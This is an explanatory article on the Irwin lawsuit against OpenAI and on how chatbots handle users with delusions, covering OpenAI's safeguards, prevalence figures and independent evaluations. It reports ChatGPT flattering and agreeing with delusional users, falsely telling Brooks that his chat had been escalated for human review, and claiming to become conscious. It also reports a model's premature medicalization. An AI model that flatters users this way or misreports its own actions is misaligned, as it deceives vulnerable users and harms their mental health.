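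The timing weakens one part of Irwin's legal case and strengthens another. Although his lawyers quote the post-mortem at length on the ratings signal, OpenAI had withdrawn the update that used this signal before ChatGPT gave its worst replies. But OpenAI wrote on 2 May, 16 days before Irwin's heaviest use began, that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health. If the Times is right about GG, the company was by then knowingly running a model that it considered too flattering. Much of the argument in court is likely to be about how far knowing that a model flatters people falls short of knowing that it will feed someone's psychosis.

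### What OpenAI told the Journal

In July 2025 an OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT can feel more responsive and personal than earlier technologies, especially to vulnerable people, and "that means the stakes are higher". She said the company was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might "unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior".

OpenAI concedes here that ChatGPT can make a person's condition worse. The word "existing" leaves out the possibility that ChatGPT can start one, which Irwin's family believes happened. OpenAI also doesn't say whether ChatGPT did either to Irwin.

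Andrea Vallone, a research lead on OpenAI's safety team, said that the company was training ChatGPT to recognize signs of distress in real time and was developing ways to calm such conversations. She called this a priority and said that interactions like Irwin's were rare and therefore unfamiliar to the model.

Vallone gave the Journal no figure for "rare", and it is unclear what she based the word on. According to the Times, OpenAI had not been searching conversations for signs of psychological distress that spring, and it published an estimate only in October. Her explanation is also incomplete. A model may well handle manic users badly because it has seen few examples of them, but according to the post-mortem, training had also rewarded agreement. More examples of distress would not necessarily correct that, and unfamiliarity does not explain why ChatGPT told Irwin so confidently that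 he was well.

Miles Brundage accused OpenAI of putting new models ahead of fixing sycophancy, an issue the company avoids in these statements. He told the Journal that evidence of the danger had existed for years. He had left OpenAI before the decisions of April 2025, so his remark isn't a firsthand account of them, but the Times investigation, published four months after the Journal's article, supports him on two points. OpenAI launched HH over the objections of the team responsible for its tone, and it then kept GG for its gains in math and coding despite its flattery. The second decision is almost exactly the trade-off Brundage described.

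In OpenAI's favor, it withdrew HH within days, published an unusually frank account of the mistake, and was already working on a sycophancy test. An older model that was worse at math and science would also have served users less well in those areas. But OpenAI did not explain to the Journal how it weighed that drawback against the risk to people like Irwin, or why it left GG running while it looked for a fix.

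### From a letter to a lawsuit

The day after the Journal's article appeared, Irwin's mother wrote to OpenAI asking for help with the cost of his rehabilitation. The Tech Justice Law Project alleges that the company replied but wanted only to use Irwin as a research subject to improve its models, and that talks dragged on for six weeks while he was in psychiatric care. The lawyers attach neither her letter nor OpenAI's replies, so readers cannot tell whether the company made research a condition of helping or simply asked to study what had gone wrong, which would have required access to his chats.

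She wrote the letter on 21 July. According to the lawyers' dates, Irwin went back to ChatGPT five days later, on 26 July, and its replies returned to the delusion. OpenAI therefore had a direct report of harm before the relapse in the chats, which may make the letter's date more important than the talks. Whether OpenAI could have identified his account from her letter is not public.

Irwin sued three OpenAI companies and Altman in November 2025. Two of his five claims, for defective design and failure to warn, are based on strict liability, under which a maker can be liable for a dangerous product even if it took reasonable care. In two more, he alleges the same failings as negligence, which requires him to show that OpenAI was careless. In the fifth, he accuses the company of unfair business practices, including practicing psychotherapy without a license.

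The lawyers argue that a safer design was feasible because ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text. This comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, since a request for song lyrics is much easier to recognize than a delusion about physics. Their argument about warnings is better, because the notice on OpenAI's website that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" tells users to check facts but doesn't mention the risk to their mental health. For both kinds of claim, they allege that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in Irwin's injuries, which does not require it to have been the only cause. Evidence that chatbots amplify an illness more often than they start one would therefore not defeat the case.

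Irwin asks for damages, including punitive damages, and the return of his subscription fees. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to add prominent warnings and design features that reduce dependency, submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor, disclose its internal safety tests every year, and delete models built from his conversations. The most difficult request is that ChatGPT alert a user's emergency contact when the user expresses delusional beliefs. Aquilina and colleagues found that one model wrongly detected delusions in most of the messages that showed only distress. If the court ordered these alerts, each such mistake could send an alarming message to a user's family.

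Irwin's lawyers may first have to overcome OpenAI's terms of use, which they say require arbitration and cap the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. They argue that the terms are unconscionable and that Irwin never saw them.

In a public reply reported by Steakin, OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was reviewing the filings. It added, "We train ChatGPT to recognize and respond to signs of mental or emotional distress." That sentence describes ChatGPT in November. It doesn't cover what training GPT-4o had received by May or the talks with Irwin's mother.

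In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together Irwin's suit and eleven others and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported this, while the plaintiffs in two of the other cases opposed it. Irwin's lawyers had argued in their petition that the original eight cases involved the same product "(and even version)". That is true if "version" means GPT-4o, but the model changed several times in the relevant months, so lawyers on both sides will need to establish which update each plaintiff was using.

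The group of lawsuits has kept growing. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers expected the roughly two dozen suits to grow to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. In August, according to MLex, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. There were 33 suits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

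A central dispute in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service and that product liability law therefore doesn't apply. If the court agrees, Irwin would probably lose his two strict liability claims but could still sue for negligence. He would then have to prove that OpenAI acted carelessly, and the decision to go back to GG would be some of his most important evidence.

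## What OpenAI changed afterwards, and how well it works

On 4 August 2025, two weeks after the Journal's article, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it described such failures as rare. The same post introduced the first of several new safeguards.

### The new safeguards

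The first change was a pop-up that suggests a break during long sessions. It addresses the kind of use that Irwin's lawyers describe, hundreds of messages a day, but users can dismiss it by clicking "Keep chatting". OpenAI's posts give no figures on how many people stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has suggested nudging people to start a new chat instead. That would probably help more, because the new chat would not contain the model's earlier praise for it to imitate, though saved memories could still bring the delusion back.

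The second safeguard was training. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had so far given priority to protections against acute self-harm. Its example of another risk was a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes he can drive around the clock. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and, by showing curiosity, "could subtly reinforce it". Irwin's situation in late May was close to this.

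OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, by then GPT-5, on 3 October. Clinicians had helped it write detailed guides to good and bad replies in conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania, and it used these guides to train and score the model. It published a sample reply to a user who thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply includes a plain statement that they can't, ways to calm down, and encouragement to talk to someone he trusts or a professional. That user is frightened and begging for help, whereas Irwin was elated and wanted to talk about propulsion, so a model would have had to detect a problem in a conversation that he was mostly enjoying.

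The third change was routing, in which a program chooses the model that answers. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that, whichever model the user had picked, it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. By October, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), users of non-reasoning models were to get GPT-5 Instant in these moments instead, because it is quicker.

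Routing could have helped when Irwin asked whether he was unwell, just as a different model gave the London patient better advice. But the switch is temporary and works message by message, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). Irwin's next message about faster-than-light travel could have gone back to GPT-4o.

OpenAI also expanded its multi-turn tests, which use a whole conversation. It had conceded in August that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which tests with one question can't detect. More than 90 physicians helped OpenAI write scoring guides for long conversations. In October it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. If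 OpenAI had had a test like that in April 2025, the staff who thought the flattering update felt "off" might have had a measurement to support their concern.

OpenAI's main safeguard of 2026 so far doesn't cover delusions like Irwin's. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a separate model writes and that ChatGPT can consult in later chats for a limited time. In Irwin's case, a memory entry had instead recorded the "ChronoDrive" as a real invention. OpenAI reported that with these updates GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses across several conversations improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others. But OpenAI built the summaries for self-harm and violence, and its post does not mention delusions.

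OpenAI also said in February that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. This is a voluntary version of the emergency alerts that Irwin wants the court to order. It depends on people signing up while they are well, and Irwin would have had little reason to sign up because he had no psychiatric history.

Perhaps the simplest safeguard was to stop offering GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days because many people complained. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. People who had grown attached to the model objected both times.

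### What 0.07 percent means

On 27 October, OpenAI published its first estimate of the problem's scale in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.07 percent of users and 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Altman had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 0.07 percent would be about 560,000 people.

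About 1 in 1,400 may be "rare" from an individual user's point of view, but half a million users a week is a lot for a company deciding how many people to assign to a problem. That number also undercuts Vallone's explanation that the model was unfamiliar with such interactions, because OpenAI had plenty of conversations to learn from if it had looked for them, although only a fraction can have resembled Irwin's.

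The estimate of 560,000 counts people whose messages show signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been psychotic or manic without ever using a chatbot, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. OpenAI also warns that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough of the real cases. To illustrate with made-up error rates, since OpenAI hasn't published its own, suppose 200,000 users a week are in this kind of crisis, and the system catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 in every 2,000 other users. It would flag 180,000 people correctly and about 400,000 by mistake, for a total of 0.07 percent of users. The true number could also be higher than the estimate, since a grand theory of physics may not look like a psychiatric symptom until late.

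More importantly, the estimate leaves out ChatGPT's side of the conversation. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal searched about 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to people who seemed to believe them. People choose which chats to share, so these findings can't be used to calculate a rate for all users. But they do show that the chatbot contributed to delusional conversations in more cases than the few that had reached the news.

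### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI reported in the same October post that the new GPT-5 gave 65 percent fewer undesirable responses than the August version in difficult mental health conversations with real users. It didn't say how many there had been before. If ChatGPT had been answering a fifth of the 560,000 people badly each week, for example, a 65 percent cut would still leave about 39,000 people getting bad answers.

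In a test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the August version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's guidelines in 27 percent of them and the October version in 92 percent. The test covers isolated delusions as well as psychosis and mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), part of the model's safety documentation, gives the exact scores as 0.273 and 0.926 and states that language models did the grading.

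OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. This selection could also explain some of the jump from 27 to 92 percent. A model's replies vary by chance, so a model retested on conversations it handled badly will tend to do better even if nobody has changed it. More of the jump could come from OpenAI training the new model on the same guidelines that the graders applied.

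Human experts found a smaller improvement than the automated test did. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared replies to difficult mental health conversations and judged that the new GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o. On the automated test, undesirable replies fell by about 90 percent compared with the August GPT-5, which OpenAI had already described as better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The two sets of conversations may differ in difficulty, so the figures aren't directly comparable. I would give more weight to the clinicians' figure, though they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time across the topics they rated.

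OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Those tests did not cover delusions, so the result does not bear directly on Irwin's case.

### The warning that nobody acted on

Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks in May 2025, the same month as Irwin's crisis, convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that Adler obtained the full transcript of Brooks's conversations, which is longer than all seven Harry Potter books.

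Adler ran a set of classifiers, programs that label messages, which OpenAI had helped develop and publish, on a sample of the chats. They marked more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages in the sample as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. This figure needs a comparison, because a chatbot helping someone with a spreadsheet may also agree with nearly everything they write, and a classifier for agreement doesn't measure whether agreeing was a mistake. Still, a rate that high over weeks of talk about a world-changing discovery would have been a good reason for someone to review the chats.

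*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Adler's conclusion that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem, but the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". When Brooks finally realized what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity ...". ChatGPT could not do this, but the claim was so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, contacted the company to check.

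Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the harm and including excerpts. According to Adler, most of the replies were generic or beside the point, including advice on personalization settings. Neither the available automatic signal nor Brooks's direct complaint led anyone to step in. OpenAI told Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved its responses to people in distress.

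A detector is useful only if it triggers a response: the model changes its answer, the conversation moves to another model, or a person reads it. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues tested the first response with simulated users. They built a score for delusional language and found that the spiral weakened when the chatbot adjusted its replies to the score. Real users may not respond as consistently. OpenAI's router also acts on what it detects, but it would have helped Brooks and Irwin only if it had recognized excitement, as well as distress, as a warning sign.

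### Independent tests

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), the test closest to real life, uses the same chat logs of harmed users that Moore and colleagues studied earlier. It draws on 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long, from 18 of these users. At each of the user's messages, a new model receives the real conversation so far and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judges whether that reply endorses a delusion or shows one of 15 other behaviors.

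GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviors in 32.3 percent of the replies scored for them. The rate rose to 50.3 percent in GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6 percent in GPT-5.4, from 2026. The drop from GPT-4o is large, but about one reply in six is still a lot for someone who sends hundreds of messages a day. On sycophancy, GPT-5.4 did only about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, at roughly 21 percent.

Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation. Each additional 100 messages raised its rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points, even after they controlled for how much of that behavior the earlier replies already contained. OpenAI's concession about long conversations therefore still applied to GPT-5.4, which was released well after the company made it. Setting GPT-5.4 to reason longer reduced the rate by only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. This weakens the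 case for OpenAI's original plan to send sensitive messages to reasoning models.

These numbers have weaknesses. The automated labels are as imperfect as in the researchers' earlier study. OpenAI made both the judge and GPT-5.4, and it helped fund the work, though the findings don't especially favor it. The test also leaves out ChatGPT's memory, which may have mattered in Irwin's case. The rate of delusional behavior was 86.2 percent in the original chats, most of which came from GPT-4o, but 50.3 percent when the researchers ran GPT-4o again. Some drop was inevitable because they had selected harmful conversations, but they also suspect that memory and other features of the real product made the original replies worse.

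Another experiment found that long conversations can make some models safer. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave five models the history of a 116-turn conversation with "Lee", a fictional user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Human raters scored the models' answers to risky prompts. As the history grew longer, GPT-4o tended to get worse, while GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 intervened more. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that when Lee asked for help explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 refused to present it as true and offered to help him write that he was not okay and couldn't carry this alone.

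I suspect the two results differ mainly because the conversations differ. By the end of Lee's conversation, he thinks he can edit reality, so a model that reads all of it has overwhelming evidence that he is ill. Real logs are messier, and another 100 messages may add more flattery than evidence of illness. Nicholls and colleagues also used only one history, and they tested the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o, not the version Irwin used.

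A researcher produced that history by playing Lee in the ordinary ChatGPT app in September 2025, with GPT-5 Instant writing the replies. As the chat went on, the model took the name "Anima", claimed to be becoming conscious and helped Lee log evidence for the simulation. The conversation took place after OpenAI announced its first safeguards but before the October update.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by sending each the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who drifts from worries about privacy into psychosis. GPT-4o first described the problem in clinical terms on day 22. GPT-5.1 Instant first did so on day 7, but not consistently until day 21. Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever advised the user to step away from the chatbot, and both offered comfort and explanations and continued the conversation. Irwin's family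 had him in hospital 26 days after the start of the log that Jargon read, so recognizing the problem two weeks earlier might have mattered, but only if the chatbot had also directed him to someone else.

Most of this research tests the models through the API, a connection meant for programmers, rather than the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5, which was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Through the API, GPT-4o was nearly twice as bad as in the app, and it referred users to help one-fortieth as often. Routing may explain some of that gap. When the researchers tested the same API model again two months later, its behavior had reversed.

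A good score may therefore not apply to the version of ChatGPT people use a month later. The most recent OpenAI model in any of these tests is GPT-5.5, which rarely endorsed delusions in Aquilina and colleagues' simulated conversations. OpenAI has since released newer models.

### The cost of over-caution

A chatbot that treats every strange idea as a symptom would fail other people. Novelists write in the voices of characters who hear messages from the stars. Many religious people believe that God speaks to them, and psychiatrists don't normally call a belief a delusion if the person's faith community shares it.

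In the experiment by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the user's worries as a clinical problem on day 3 and advised him to stop talking to it. By then he had reported stress, a bad night's sleep, and ads that seemed to match his conversations, and had reasonably asked whether companies could track people closely enough to influence them. The researchers call the response "premature medicalization" and argue that it cut the conversation short before the model had tried to help him test his fears. But they knew that their script ended in psychosis, and they didn't run a second one about a man who was merely worried about his privacy, so their study can't show how often such an early alarm would be false.

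A model can also score low for delusional behavior and still handle other risks poorly. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was among the best in *DelusionEval* on delusions and sycophancy, but when users talked about harming themselves or others, it discouraged them in only 5 percent of its replies, compared with 63.2 percent for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI is aware of the risk of overreacting. It tested its safety summaries in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. This is reassuring about ordinary conversations, but it is little evidence about the small minority of users most likely to trigger a false alarm. Turley's statement on routing was a response to "strong reactions" from users who had noticed the system switching models.

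A chatbot also can't simply make an exception for fiction. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning of a larger Qwen model and found that it often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing. Irwin was serious in his conversations with ChatGPT, even though his log also read like role-play.

However, a model could have given Irwin much of what he needed without diagnosing him. When he asked for flaws in his theory, it could have said that the theory was untested and conflicted with relativity. A healthy hobbyist would lose nothing by hearing the same. The model could then wait for stronger signs, such as days without sleep or a direct question about his own sanity, before making the harder judgement of whether to tell someone that he may be ill.
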